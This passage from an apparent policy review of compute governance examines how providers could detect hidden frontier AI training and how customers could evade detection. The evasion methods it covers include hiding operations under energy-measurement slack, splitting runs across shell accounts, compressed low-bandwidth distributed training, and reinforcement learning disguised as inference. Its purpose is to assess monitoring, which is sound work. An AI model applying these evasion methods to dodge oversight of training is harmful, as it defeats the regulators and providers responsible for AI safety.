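where e is the average energy per operation and E₀ is overhead, such as the power an idle chip draws. The inspector knows D and measures E, but doesn't know e. Across all the formats and data that Kimpson and colleagues tried on an A100, e ranged from 0.786 to 19.5 picojoules, a factor of about 25.

Checking the declared number format narrows this to the 1.10 to 2.19 picojoules mentioned earlier, which were for 16-bit arithmetic. But an honest customer might have used costly data, so the inspector has to accept any total up to the top of that range. An evader can use cheap data for the declared work and spend the energy it saves on hidden operations. The most it can hide is

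X = [(e_max − e_min)·D + S] / e_hidden

where S is the uncertainty in the overhead and e_hidden is the energy cost of one hidden operation. The lowest cost they used for a hidden operation was 0.51 picojoules, for 8-bit arithmetic. Each declared operation could therefore provide cover for (2.19 − 1.10) / 0.51 ≈ 2.1 hidden ones.

Hidden work also needs time on the chip. If the declared work takes up a share h of the chip's capacity, only 1 − h is left, though an A100 does 8-bit arithmetic twice as fast as 16-bit. Measured against the most 16-bit work the chip could do in the same period, the hidden work can't exceed the smaller of

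2.14h + 0.26 and 2(1 − h).

The first limit comes from energy, and the 0.26 in it is the uncertainty in the overhead. This limit rises with h because more declared work makes it possible to conceal more hidden work. The second limit falls as h rises because declared work leaves less capacity for hidden work. The two limits meet at h ≈ 0.42, where both equal 1.16. In the worst case, the meter can't rule out hidden work equal to 1.16 times the chip's entire declared capacity.

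Real schedules may be unable to reach that figure, because it assumes that the declared work, the hidden work and the overhead all use as little energy as possible at the same time. To measure how much a customer could hide in practice, Kimpson and colleagues built pairs of runs, one honest and one cheating, with the same declared work and closely matched energy use. The best cheating run hid 0.41 of the chip's capacity and still passed the energy test.

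If that fraction held for the example cluster in the first section, which could perform about 2.5 × 10^26 operations in 90 days at peak speed, the hidden work would come to about 10^26 operations, the American threshold. But useful work would be harder to hide. The figure of 0.51 picojoules comes from multiplying zeros, which computes nothing, and the hidden work in the best cheating run used almost as little energy per operation. When Kimpson and colleagues ran part of a real language model in 8-bit arithmetic, each operation used about five times as much energy.

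### What the strictest bound demands

More information can reduce the bound a great deal. Each row of the table keeps the conditions in the rows above it.

| What the inspector knows or assumes | Most work that could be hidden, relative to declared capacity |
|---|---|
| The declared number format is correct | 1.16 |
| The energy cost of the declared work is known from running it again | 0.34 |
| Hidden work costs at least as much per operation as the language-model test | 0.071 |
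| The chip was in use throughout, so its overhead was never that of a cold chip | 0.059 |

The inspector can measure how much energy the declared work uses by rerunning it on trusted hardware, but that hardware has to use nearly the same energy per operation as the original. Kimpson and colleagues assumed a difference of 0.05 picojoules. They found that A100s of the same model agreed to within 2 to 3%, but didn't compare different models or cooling systems.

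The inspector also has to know the original chip's clock speed. A faster clock usually needs a higher voltage, and energy per operation rises with the square of the voltage. Kimpson and colleagues estimate that this could change the energy per operation by a factor of about 1.5, though they couldn't vary the clock speed to check. If the inspector doesn't know the clock speed, the bound stays near 1, and rerunning the work gains almost nothing. In their view, no trustworthy way to establish the clock speed is ready for use, although an antenna beside the rack might pick it up. A cloud provider could try to lock the clock speed on its own machines, provided the customer's software couldn't change it.

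The fall from 0.34 to 0.071 depends on an assumption about the evader. Nobody can check how many resources hidden work uses, and the two configurations in the language-model test don't establish the minimum for all useful computation. If we assume instead that hidden training would use 16-bit numbers, because 8-bit integers are poorly suited to training a frontier model, the worst case falls from 1.16 to 0.66.

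On the same example cluster, even 0.059 would be about 1.5 × 10^25 operations, more than the European threshold. The measurements come from individual A100s, and Kimpson and colleagues don't extend the bound to a whole data centre, where an evader could also choose how to spread the declared work among the chips.

### Counting hours instead

Baker, Kulp and colleagues suggest avoiding energy altogether by comparing the hours that chips were in use with the hours the declared work should have needed:

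hours accounted for = declared operations / (peak operations per hour × utilisation)

A provider already knows the total hours from billing, but utilisation is harder to establish. Baker and colleagues say it can range from below 1% to around 90%. A cautious inspector assumes a high figure, so that a customer can't gain hidden capacity by running its declared work more efficiently than expected. But this can make an honest customer look as if it is hiding work. In Scher and Thiergart's example, inference uses 20% of a chip's capacity. If the inspector assumed 40%, half of an honest customer's hours would be unexplained.

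With the signature check, a provider could instead credit every hour in which the readings match a declared job, so slow but honest work would get full credit. Baker and colleagues warn that an evader might learn to finish the declared work in fewer hours without changing its signature, which would free capacity for other work. They recommend finding out how feasible this is before relying on signatures to account for a customer's computation.

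## Can a customer escape by splitting a run across accounts, providers or sites?

The earlier sections cover methods for inferring what a single job, chip or building is doing. A customer who splits a run into small, lawful pieces may not need to hide what any one of them is doing.

Seferis and Fist describe two ways to split a run, both forms of compute structuring. In sequential splitting, one job trains the model for a while and saves it. The next job, perhaps under another account or with another provider, loads the partly trained model and continues training it. In parallel splitting, the jobs run at the same time, each on its own copy of the model, and exchange updates.

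Sequential splitting adds little work because the training itself hardly changes, and the main addition is the handover. A trillion-parameter model, saved with the numbers its optimizer needs, takes up about 12 terabytes (TB), which a 10-gigabit-per-second connection can transfer in under three hours. Parallel splitting requires communication throughout the run, which is a large part of why developers normally put all the chips in one place.

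### Adding up the pieces

Seferis and Fist propose two algorithms. The first classifies individual jobs by comparing three figures with thresholds: total operations, operations per second and the bandwidth between machines. It classifies a job as training if it exceeds all three thresholds, and as "potentially training" if it exceeds one or two. The provider can rule out a job only if it stays below all three and the customer hasn't declared it as training.

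The second algorithm adds up the operations in combinations of one customer's remaining jobs. It combines jobs that run one after another, jobs that run at the same time and exchange more than a set amount of data, and mixtures of the two. If a combined total exceeds the legal threshold, or a combined rate exceeds the rate threshold, the algorithm marks the customer for inspection. Taken literally, it has to check every subset of the jobs, and 200 jobs have about 10^60 subsets. A provider could avoid this by linking any two parallel jobs that exchange enough data and adding up each connected group.

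Seferis and Fist suggest setting the first algorithm's threshold for total operations at 10^24, a hundredth of the American legal threshold, so that it also catches fairly small pieces of a larger run. They would set the rate threshold so low that anyone staying below it would need three or four years to train a frontier model. For a run of 10^26 FLOP over three years, the rate threshold would be about 10^18 operations a second.

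### One run, split two ways

The example run from the first section performs 10^26 FLOP in 90 days, or about 1.3 × 10^19 operations a second. If the customer splits it into 20 sequential jobs of four and a half days each, each job performs 5 × 10^24 operations, below both the European and the American thresholds. But each job uses the whole cluster, so it runs at about 13 times the rate threshold, and the algorithm would mark the customer for inspection during the first job. Slowing down enough to stay under the rate threshold would stretch the run to three years.

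Now suppose the customer splits the same run into 200 parallel jobs, each using 160 H100s for 90 days. Each job performs 5 × 10^23 operations at 6.4 × 10^16 a second, below both compute thresholds. (The algorithm refers to a job's "theoretical" operations. If that means what the chips could have done at peak speed, each job comes to 1.25 × 10^24 and just exceeds the first threshold, but slightly smaller jobs would not.)

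Detecting the parallel split depends on two network measurements, whereas the sequential split is obvious from the speed of the computation. The first measurement is the bandwidth between servers. Training a large model on 160 chips normally takes fast connections, so the bandwidth test should still mark each job as potentially training. The second is how much data the jobs exchange. If they exchange enough, the second algorithm adds them together, and the total comes to 10^26.

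### The same thresholds catch inference

Seferis and Fist argue that disguise can only add activity to a job and never reduce the computation, speed or bandwidth that training needs. This is a good argument about computation, because fake internet traffic or extra calculations can't bring a job below a threshold that the training alone exceeds. It is weaker for bandwidth, because a customer can redesign the training to communicate less.

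Disguising training as another workload does little to avoid the thresholds, because they barely distinguish between the two. At 40% utilisation, about 2,600 H100s exceed the rate threshold, so a company using 32,000 chips to serve a chatbot would be flagged for inspection too. The algorithm sets no minimum duration, so a customer could trigger it by renting 2,600 chips for an afternoon.

Seferis and Fist accept these false alarms because they would rather inspect unnecessarily than miss a run, and they assume that few customers work at this scale. That may have been truer when they wrote. According to Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025), the world had AI chips equivalent to about 15.7 million H100s by the end of 2025, enough for about 6,000 clusters of 2,600 each. There would be far fewer customers than clusters, since a few companies control a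 large share of the chips, but inspectors might still have more cases than they could examine by hand. A provider could use the thresholds as a first filter, then run the classifiers from earlier sections on the flagged cases.

Nobody knows how often this would work. Seferis and Fist ran no experiment and give no detection or false-alarm rates. Their claim that detection is likely feasible rests on assumptions about what providers can record and share.

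### What if nobody links the accounts?

The second algorithm starts from a customer's identity. If one developer rents under several names, the algorithm treats each name as a separate customer and never adds up the jobs across names.

This matters much more for parallel splitting. If the customer in the example spread its 20 sequential jobs over 20 shell companies, each job would still exceed the rate threshold. With 200 parallel jobs under 200 names, no customer would exceed either compute threshold, and nobody would calculate the total.

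Seferis and Fist assume that providers verify their customers' identities and report large jobs to a central body, using coded identifiers if they want to keep names private. These codes help only if two providers can tell they are dealing with the same party, which depends on how good their identity checks are. The central body could instead link jobs by the traffic between them, whatever names the customers gave. But providers would have to tell it which outside addresses each customer's machines communicate with, which is much more intrusive than reporting totals.

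The proposal also assumes that fewer than ten providers can host a frontier run. But many smaller companies can host 160 chips, so splitting a run increases the number of providers that would have to take part. In 2023, Egan and Heim called for providers to work together against evasion and asked the US government to explain how competitors could share information without breaking antitrust law. They also suggested that companies with large computing facilities of their own might have to keep similar records. Otherwise, a developer could train partly on its own chips, and no cloud provider would see that part.

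### Training with less communication

Splitting a run in parallel across distant sites used to be impractical because the sites had to exchange too much data. A model with a trillion parameters has 2,000 gigabytes (GB) of gradients at two bytes each. If copies of the model at different sites exchange gradients every 10 seconds, each copy has to send 200 GB a second. Data centres can supply that much bandwidth internally, but the internet generally can't. Epoch AI calculates that training a model of 671 billion parameters this way over ordinary home connections would take 5,000 years.

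In 2023, researchers at Google DeepMind introduced DiLoCo, short for distributed low-communication training. Each group of chips starts with the same parameters, θ, and trains alone for many steps. Group m ends up with slightly different parameters, θ_m. The groups then average their changes:

Δ = (1/M) × Σ (θ − θ_m)

where M is the number of groups. A second optimizer treats Δ as if it were a gradient and uses it to update θ, and the groups start again from the result. Epoch AI reports that groups could take up to 500 steps between exchanges with only a small loss of performance. For the trillion-parameter model, that means sending 2 TB every 5,000 seconds, an average of 0.4 GB a second.

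Plain DiLoCo still sends its data in large bursts. A later version, Streaming DiLoCo, divides the parameters into fragments and exchanges them at different times while the chips keep computing. Both versions synchronize the groups, so one slow group can delay the rest.

*Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (Douillard, Rush and colleagues, 2026) removed that requirement. In its system, a central program merges updates from whichever groups are ready and gives more weight to groups that have processed more data. Groups can drop out, rejoin or use different generations of chip. With eight groups, a 5-billion-parameter model averaged 69.8% on a set of text tests, compared with 70.1% after ordinary training, and its training used about a hundredth of the bandwidth. The method also matched ordinary training at 9 billion parameters, the largest size in these comparisons.

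The researchers mainly wanted to keep training running through hardware failures. In a simulation with 1.2 million chips and frequent failures, training split across eight separate groups of chips spent 88% of its time on useful work, compared with 58% for ordinary training that can adapt to the loss of chips. Honest developers may well adopt such methods for this reason, and if they do, providers couldn't treat occasional exchanges between clusters as a sign of evasion.

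Customers can also compress each update. *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) describes a run in which each participant sent only the largest 1 in 64 values, using 14 bits for each value and its position. Participants stored what they left out and added it to later updates. The compressed updates were 146 times smaller than full updates with 32-bit values, or 73 times smaller than full updates with the two-byte values in the example.

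The table applies these reductions to the trillion-parameter model over 90 days.

| How the copies exchange updates | Average sent by each copy | Total sent by each copy |
|---|---|---|
| In full, every 10 seconds | 200 GB/s | 1.6 million TB |
| In full, 500 times less often | 0.4 GB/s | 3,100 TB |
| Compressed 73-fold, 500 times less often | 0.0055 GB/s | 43 TB |

The last row is about 44 megabits a second, less than many home connections can upload. Nobody has shown that a model this large would learn well under both reductions at once. Covenant-72B exchanged updates every 30 steps, far more often than the table assumes.

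### How large are decentralised runs?

Low-communication training has scaled a good deal since Seferis and Fist concluded that it might not. At the time, researchers had tested it on models of up to about a billion parameters, using four servers.

INTELLECT-1, a 2024 run, trained a 10-billion-parameter model on up to 112 H100s in 14 groups. Covenant-72B trained a 72-billion-parameter model on about 1.1 trillion tokens. Up to 20 participants contributed to each update, and each participant had at least eight NVIDIA B200 chips. The run used about 5 × 10^23 FLOP, still only a twentieth of the European threshold and a two-hundredth of the American one.

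Covenant-72B spent 94.5% of its time computing, compared with about 82% for INTELLECT-1. Once trained, Covenant-72B scored 67.1% on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. LLaMA-2-70B, which Meta trained in a conventional cluster on nearly twice as many tokens, scored 65.6% but did better on several other tests. The two training runs used different data and methods, so this comparison can't show how much the infrequent exchanges reduced learning.

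A different design splits up the model itself. In *Agora*, Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues (2026) divided an 8.6-billion-parameter model into seven stages and spread them among volunteers, most of whom had consumer GPUs. Over 40 days, 330 machines contributed, joining 669 times and leaving 607 times. The run processed 63% as many tokens per unit of available computing power as a conventional H100 cluster. This is a stricter measure than Covenant-72B's 94.5%, which accounts only for time lost to communication.

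Small clusters may not have enough memory to train a frontier model. Training commonly takes about 16 bytes of memory per parameter, or 16 TB for a trillion parameters, and 160 H100s together have 12.8 TB. The customer in the example would have to use larger clusters, train a smaller model or divide each copy of the model between clusters. If a copy is divided, the clusters must again communicate frequently, because they have to exchange intermediate results for every small batch. Avraham and colleagues compressed these messages about a hundredfold to make this practical.

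Large companies have reasons other than concealment to train across several sites. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) distinguishes their plans to connect large clusters from community projects that pool computers over the internet. Google DeepMind (2026) trained a 12-billion-parameter model across four US regions, using connections of 2 to 5 gigabits a second. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?* sketches a 10-gigawatt run across a dozen sites, though it expects companies to build bigger individual sites first. Each of those dozen sites would be far too large to escape a compute threshold, but as multi-site training becomes normal, splitting a run across locations becomes less suspicious.

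### What does splitting cost?

Using more groups makes training less efficient, because each explores its own direction and averaging loses some of the progress. Epoch AI puts the loss from using eight groups instead of one at the equivalent of a 1.5-fold cut in computation. If every further eightfold increase costs the same again, M groups need

1.5^(log₈ M)

times as much computation for the same result. For 200 groups, that is about 2.8 times. The example run would take about 250 days instead of 90, or need 90,000 chips instead of 32,000. The delay is still within Seferis and Fist's 18-month limit. But the extra work would also take each job to 1.4 × 10^24 operations, above the first algorithm's threshold, and dividing the run further would make it less efficient still.

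In *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, Rahman (2026) built a simulator to estimate these costs in a harsher setting. The evader owns its hardware, has about two years, and keeps every site below 16 H100-equivalents, the registration limit in the draft treaty on superintelligence from the previous section. The sites communicate at 100 megabits a second.

| Effective training computation | Sites needed | Hardware cost | Ordinary run that would give an equally good model |
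|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 FLOP | 2 | $1.6 million | 1.3 × 10^24 FLOP |
| 10^25 FLOP | 34 | $31 million | 6.4 × 10^24 FLOP |
| 10^26 FLOP | 4,706 | $3.8 billion | 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP |

The first column already allows for the inefficiency of distributed training. The last also allows for the size of the model, since small sites have to train a smaller one on far more data than is ideal. Rahman concludes that an evader could get past the American threshold for $3.8 billion. In the simulation, however, the resulting model is only as good as one from a well-designed ordinary run a fifth of that size. The evader would have broken the rule without getting a model of the quality that the threshold normally implies. (Rahman considers this adjustment too harsh for modest amounts of extra data, which developers often use on purpose, but here the excess is about 50-fold.)

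These estimates are less certain for the largest runs. The simulator relies on experiments with at most 16 billion parameters and 16 copies of the model, and extrapolates to models up to 300 times as large and up to 250 times as many copies. With more cautious assumptions about compressing the messages between parts of a model, the quality-adjusted computation at 2,000 sites falls by about half. Rahman also assumes that the evader can find tens of trillions of tokens of good data without repeating any. The results for 10^24 and 10^25 FLOP require less extrapolation.

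A cloud customer would have an easier time than the evader in Rahman's simulation, because the customer could rent bigger clusters with better connections. Raising the simulated bandwidth to one gigabit per second cuts the hardware cost of a 10^25 FLOP run from $31 million to $13 million.

This is also why Epoch AI's reassuring forecast doesn't fully answer whether a cloud customer could escape detection by splitting a run. Epoch AI found that the largest decentralised runs had used about a thousandth of the computation of frontier models. Their computation was growing about 20-fold a year, compared with fivefold for frontier models, but Epoch AI didn't expect them to catch up this decade. The largest active network it found was training Covenant-72B at 9 × 10^17 operations a second, and would have needed three and a half years to reach 10^26 operations.

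Epoch AI thinks bandwidth is unlikely to be the main obstacle, but doubts that these projects can assemble enough chips. It compares them with two existing networks. The volunteer project Folding@home had enough capacity at its peak to support a run of about 2 × 10^25 FLOP in 100 days. The Bitcoin network's equipment is worth an estimated $30 billion, and the same money spent on AI hardware would support about 3 × 10^27 FLOP. A rich developer that wants to evade a threshold can rent chips instead of relying on volunteers, and connect them using methods the open projects have already published.

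### Would the provider still see the traffic?

Seferis and Fist think a provider could still detect a split run. Even if the customer cut the data exchanged a thousandfold, they argue, a large amount would still leave the cluster at regular intervals. An ordinary training run has little reason to exchange data with the outside world, so a provider could flag any apparent training job that does.

Rahman reaches nearly the opposite conclusion, rating monitoring by internet companies as very unlikely to work, whether the evader is a company or a government. In Rahman's simulation, each site in a run above 10^25 FLOP uses less than 40 megabits a second, below the average upload speed of a US household. The traffic would be encrypted, and the evader could make its timing irregular without slowing the training.

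The disagreement is partly about who is watching. An internet company would have to find the sites among millions of connections. A cloud provider has an easier task because it already knows which customers rent large clusters and can measure how much data each one sends, but the amount may still be unremarkable.

Which customers a provider would catch depends heavily on the limit it sets, as the table above shows. Seferis and Fist would estimate how much data ordinary parallel training exchanges and set the limit a few orders of magnitude lower. A limit a thousand times lower would be 1,600 TB over 90 days. That would catch the customer who only exchanges updates less often, at 3,100 TB, but miss the one who also compresses them, at 43 TB. Catching the second customer would take a limit nearly 40,000 times below ordinary training, which many honest customers would exceed. For example, a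 customer who copied a 2 TB model to outside storage once a day would send 180 TB over the 90 days.

Incoming traffic may be easier to spot. In Covenant-72B, each participant downloaded the others' updates. If 200 copies of a trillion-parameter model did this, each would receive about 5.4 TB per exchange, more than twice the size of an uncompressed update. A central server could merge the updates before participants download them, as in Google's system, but the merged update would contain more non-zero values and so compress less well.

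The published figures for Covenant-72B suggest that its traffic was larger than the reported download limit implies. At the stated compression, a participant would download a total of about 38 GB from 19 others each round. Lidin and colleagues report that communication took 70 seconds with downloads limited to 500 megabits a second, but at that speed 38 GB would take about ten minutes. The figures would fit if the limit was 500 megabytes a second, which is much faster than a typical home connection.

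Even when a provider notices the traffic, it may not learn where the rest of the run is. Covenant-72B's participants exchanged updates through a commercial storage service instead of connecting to one another directly. A provider hosting one participant would have seen data going to and from a storage company, as it does for many customers. The second algorithm looks for jobs that exchange data with each other, so it would need the storage company's records to link the participants' jobs.

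The customer can also truthfully declare each piece as a small, lawful training job. The provider then has to work out why a small job keeps exchanging data with outside systems, which the customer could plausibly explain as backups or training data stored elsewhere. Capping the traffic would remove the need to interpret it, but a cap restricts customers rather than detecting hidden training.

Evidence from outside the data centre may be more useful here. Rahman rates whistleblower programmes highly against companies, because a run spread over hundreds of sites needs many more people than one in a single building. Rahman also expects investigators to notice such large hardware purchases. Whistleblowers and purchase records would reveal less about a cloud customer, which needs fewer staff and buys no hardware, but someone still has to pay for all the accounts.

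Network monitoring is least useful when the pieces of a split run barely communicate. Seferis and Fist acknowledge that this is the one case their method can't handle. Their example is a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only some of its parts, called experts. Researchers have trained such experts separately and combined them afterwards, though on a far smaller scale than a frontier run. If that worked at frontier scale, each job would look like an independent training run until the customer combined the results.

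## What if the training itself looks like inference?

The classifiers in the earlier sections look for chips that are updating a model's parameters. That was a good enough definition of training when developers used nearly all their computation for pre-training, the first stage, in which a model learns to predict the next token in trillions of tokens of text. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), for example, lists 2.788 million GPU-hours of training, of which pre-training took 2.664 million. Post-training, which turns the pre-trained model into a useful assistant, took 5,000, or about 0.2%.

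Developers have since moved much more computation into reinforcement learning, a kind of post-training in which a model learns from its own attempts at tasks. Producing those attempts is inference, and it can take up most of the chips' time. A classifier may therefore label a large training stage as inference, mostly correctly, even when the customer isn't trying to hide it.

### Learning from attempts

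Gholipour, Assuncao and colleagues (2026), in *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models*, describe the process as a loop:

1. The developer's software picks a batch of tasks, such as maths problems.
2. The model generates several attempts at each task, using the same software that serves models to the public.
3. Another program scores the attempts, for instance by checking the final answer or running the code that the model wrote.
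4. The trainer uses the scores to compute gradients and update the parameters.
5. The generating machines load the new parameters and start on the next batch.

One common method, GRPO, gives each attempt a weight

A = (r − μ) / σ

where r is the attempt's score, and μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the scores for all attempts at the same task. Suppose the model tries a problem eight times and gets it right twice, scoring one for a right answer and zero for a wrong one. Then μ is 0.25 and σ is about 0.43, so each right attempt gets a weight of about 1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. The update makes the model more likely to write text like the right attempts. If all eight are right, or all eight wrong, every weight is zero and the model learns nothing from them.

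Generation is slow because the model writes one token at a time, and a few long attempts can delay a whole batch. Gholipour and colleagues cite measurements in which generation took roughly 70%, 85% and over 90% of the time in each training step. In their own tests, it took 49%, or 58% when the model reasoned longer. *ReFlow* (2026) reports around 80%.

### Most of the time, but a quarter of the arithmetic

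Those are shares of time, but the legal thresholds are set in operations. Generating a token takes about a third as many operations as training on it, according to *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (2025). If the developer trains once on every attempt, generation accounts for 1 / (1 + 3) = 25% of the operations. The share rises if the developer discards some attempts.

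If generation takes 80% of the chip-hours and does 25% of the operations, the chips do 12 times as many operations per hour during updates as during generation. If utilisation is 40% during updates, it averages about 11% over the whole loop. In its cost estimates, Epoch AI similarly assumes utilisation of 5 to 20% for reinforcement learning, compared with 15 to 35% for pre-training.

At 11% utilisation, the example cluster from the first section would need about 340 days instead of 90 to perform 10^26 operations. This longer run makes reinforcement learning easier to notice on a customer's bill than pre-training of the same size, though it is harder for a classifier to recognise.

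### How much do developers spend on it?

The largest developers seldom publish the split. *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (Morrison, Smith and Strubell, 2026), one of the most detailed public accounts, reports measurements from the development of Olmo 3, a family of open models with 7 and 32 billion parameters. Reinforcement learning took 1.4 million GPU-hours, or 17% of the total, counting experiments and failed runs but not the generation of synthetic data. Generating attempts, which averaged more than 10,000 tokens each, used 87% of the energy in the post-training of the 32-billion-parameter reasoning model.

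Some companies have gone further. Palazzolo's *Why xAI Spent So Much on Reinforcement Learning* reports that xAI said it used ten times as much computation on reinforcement learning for Grok 4 as for Grok 3. Cursor, which makes programming software, announced in *Introducing Composer 1.5* a coding model whose post-training used more computation than the pre-training of the model it started from, but gave no absolute figures. Kourabi and Patel (2026) wrote in January that the leading labs were focusing on scaling up reinforcement learning and that it was producing major gains.

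Shifting computation from pre-training to post-training can even reduce the total needed to train a model. Epoch AI believes that OpenAI trained GPT-5 with less computation than GPT-4.5, partly because extra post-training brought better returns than extra pre-training.

### Generating on one machine, learning on another

In the simplest arrangement, the same GPUs alternate between generating attempts and updating the model. Asynchronous designs do both at once. The trainer updates the model using whichever attempts have finished, even though a slightly older version generated them, while the generating machines continue without waiting. *Miles v0.1* (2026) describes asynchronous training software that will not start unless the two jobs run on separate groups of GPUs. The generating GPUs pause only to load new parameters.

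The groups don't have to be in the same country or belong to the same company. According to the *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026), Cursor had another company, Fireworks AI, generate the attempts for its next model on clusters in the United States and Europe. These clusters had no direct connection to the training cluster, which updated the parameters. After each step, the training cluster uploaded the changes to cloud storage, and the generating clusters downloaded them. The model had about a trillion parameters, but the changes compressed to a few gigabytes.

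Other designs bring training and inference closer together. *CTRL* (2026) runs generation and learning simultaneously on the same GPUs, which kept four H100s active 96% of the time, compared with 83% when two GPUs handled generation and two handled learning. An honest customer's use of it would look a lot like the side-by-side runs in Kimpson's signature test, where training used the capacity left over from inference. *ROSE* (2026) proposes generating attempts on GPUs that normally serve users, when they have spare capacity. The same chip, running the same software, could then serve users in the morning and produce training data in the afternoon.

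### What would a monitor see?

If a machine only generates attempts, its chip readings should look like those of ordinary inference. *RL in the Wild* (2025) reports that generation usually strains a chip's memory more than its arithmetic units, while the updates strain the arithmetic units more.

A provider that uses power draw to find training may flag the wrong machines. In Olmo 3's case, the GPUs generating attempts drew about 600 watts each, while the GPUs updating the model averaged 130 to 220 watts because they sat idle about three-quarters of the time, waiting for those attempts. Total energy, which Rahman and Tajdari emphasise, doesn't help a provider compare two groups of machines doing different parts of one job.

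A current probe looks for the dip that accompanies an optimizer update, and a generating machine performs no such update. Following Gargiulo and Kulp, Kimpson counts a window as training only if it contains at least one complete optimizer step, so a classifier that labels the generating machine as doing inference is correct by that definition. The generating software pauses to load new parameters, which could also produce a dip, but nobody has checked whether a probe would confuse the two dips.

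The facility meter has a similar limitation. Kimpson and colleagues built their tracker only for synchronous training, and they warn that processing large batches of text offline can produce a similar rhythm. Generating attempts is also batch work, so the tracker might sometimes flag it for reasons unrelated to parameter updates. When generation and updates alternate, power use should also rise and fall over each full loop, as the last long attempts finish and the update begins. A meter might detect that slower rhythm in a long enough recording.

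A customer would probably pass a signature check if it declared that it was serving a model and used that same model and software to generate attempts for training. The provider can't tell from power readings who sent the prompts or how the outputs were used.

Network traffic looks more promising. Gholipour and colleagues point out that in reinforcement learning the trainer sends tasks in batches, while a public service gets requests whenever users send them. The machines generating responses also need new parameters after every update or every few updates. A company serving a finished model has little reason to replace its parameters many times a day. But each transfer is only a few gigabytes, which is not much traffic for a large cluster, and encryption would stop the provider from confirming what it contained.

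Nobody appears to have tested any of this, and no published workload classifier has been evaluated on reinforcement learning. Rahman and Tajdari's recorded training runs consist of supervised training, training shared between GPUs, LoRA and disguised training. The disguises they call "training-as-inference" still update a model on the monitored chip. Gargiulo and Kulp's recordings contain no reinforcement learning either.

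The closest evidence concerns the machines that update the model. When the same GPUs generate and learn, their workload resembles training diluted with inference. Rahman and Tajdari's classifier caught 87% of runs diluted this way when it had not been trained on examples of that strategy. A separate trainer that spends most of its time waiting is more like their runs padded with idle time, of which the classifier caught 97.6% in the same kind of test. So a provider hosting the trainer has a fair chance of recognising it, though it would see only part of the job.

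### Capable models without a big training run

A developer can also use inference to generate training data. Morrison and colleagues report that generating synthetic data for Olmo 3 took about 4.9 million GPU-hours on a supercomputer. Those GPUs were slower than the ones used for training, so the hours aren't comparable, but the estimated carbon emissions were slightly higher than for all the final training runs combined. This work doesn't update any model's parameters, and a developer can do it months before training, with a different provider. Cursor reports in *Introducing Composer 2.5* that it used 25 times as many synthetic tasks for that model as for Composer 2.

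In distillation, a developer trains one model on the outputs of another, usually stronger, model. DeepSeek did this when it transferred reasoning ability from its R1 models to V3 during post-training. V3's post-training took 5,000 GPU-hours, or about 7 × 10^21 operations at 40% utilisation, which is less than a thousandth of the European threshold. DeepSeek's total doesn't list the computation for generating R1's answers separately, and it excludes the computation used to train R1. If the stronger model belongs to someone else, the developer can buy the answers, and its own cloud provider then sees a small fine-tuning job.

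Starting from an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download, saves even more. Cursor built Composer 2 on Kimi K2.5, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, by training it further on code and then applying reinforcement learning. The model's score on Cursor's own coding benchmark rose from 36.0 to 61.3, compared with 58.2 for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and 63.9 for OpenAI's GPT-5.4. The improvement was less clear on a public test, SWE-bench Multilingual, where Composer 2 scored 73.7 and Moonshot reported 73.0 for the original model.

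Composer 2 is a specialized model, so it doesn't show that this approach produces a model that is better at everything. But a provider watching Cursor's machines could not have observed the pre-training, because another company had already done it.

### How do the laws count this computation?

The EU AI Act's recitals count the computation used in all activities meant to improve a model before release, including pre-training, synthetic data generation and fine-tuning. Generating attempts for reinforcement learning seems to fit that description too. Under the European Commission's guidelines, a company that modifies someone else's general-purpose model takes on the duties of a model's developer if the modification uses more than a third of the computation that trained the original. Composer 1.5's post-training would be well over that threshold if its base model came from another company.

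California counts the computation used in the original training run and in any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material changes that the developer makes. A company that adapts an open-weight model therefore apparently has to count the computation its original developer used. California's definition doesn't mention synthetic data. New York's legislature passed a bill in 2025 that also covered models distilled from a frontier model, if the distillation cost more than $5 million. New York's amended definition relies on the computation threshold instead.

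These rules count generation, which a classifier that counts only updates leaves out. Suppose a customer performs 10^26 operations of reinforcement learning, a quarter of them in generation. Even if the classifier were perfect, it would count only 7.5 × 10^25 operations, which is below the American threshold. A provider that hosted only the generating machines would count none. The developer could add up the total from its own records, but a provider trying to catch a dishonest developer doesn't have them.

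### Is it enough to watch for pre-training?

Pre-training still takes a lot of compute. For the larger Olmo 3 model, it took about 1.05 million GPU-hours, roughly 70% of the total for the final runs of the whole family. Post-training specific to that model's reasoning version took 97,000 GPU-hours.

Reinforcement learning also depends on having a good pre-trained model to start from. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) looked for the best way to divide a training budget between pre-training and reinforcement learning. For a model with 20 million parameters, the best share for reinforcement learning rose from 5% to 32% as the budget grew, so pre-training still took most of it. That model is tiny by current standards, so the result may not hold at frontier scale.

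A more general reason to expect pre-training to last is that it gives a model more information per token than reinforcement learning does. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* explains that a model learns something from every token in pre-training. In reinforcement learning, it may get only a score at the end of a long attempt. A right-or-wrong score carries at most one bit of information, and Olmo 3 generated more than 10,000 tokens on average for each score.

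Developers' plans also suggest that large pre-training runs will continue. Bob McGrew, formerly OpenAI's head of research, wrote that "pre-training isn't dead" in a post quoted in Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* McGrew thought companies were using up the easier gains from reasoning first. Cursor says it is training a much larger model from scratch, with ten times as much total computation.

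A company that wants to build a new frontier model from scratch therefore probably still needs a pre-training run that providers can look for with the methods in the earlier sections, which is a good reason to keep those methods. This reasoning doesn't apply to a company that starts from a published model, and as open-weight models improve, customers can do more without any pre-training of their own.

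### Counting everything, or testing the result

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* warns that the distinction between training and inference may no longer be a reliable boundary for regulation, and suggests compute accounting as one alternative. A rule could cover all the computation that goes into a model, whatever type of job performed it, and the European definition already comes close to this.

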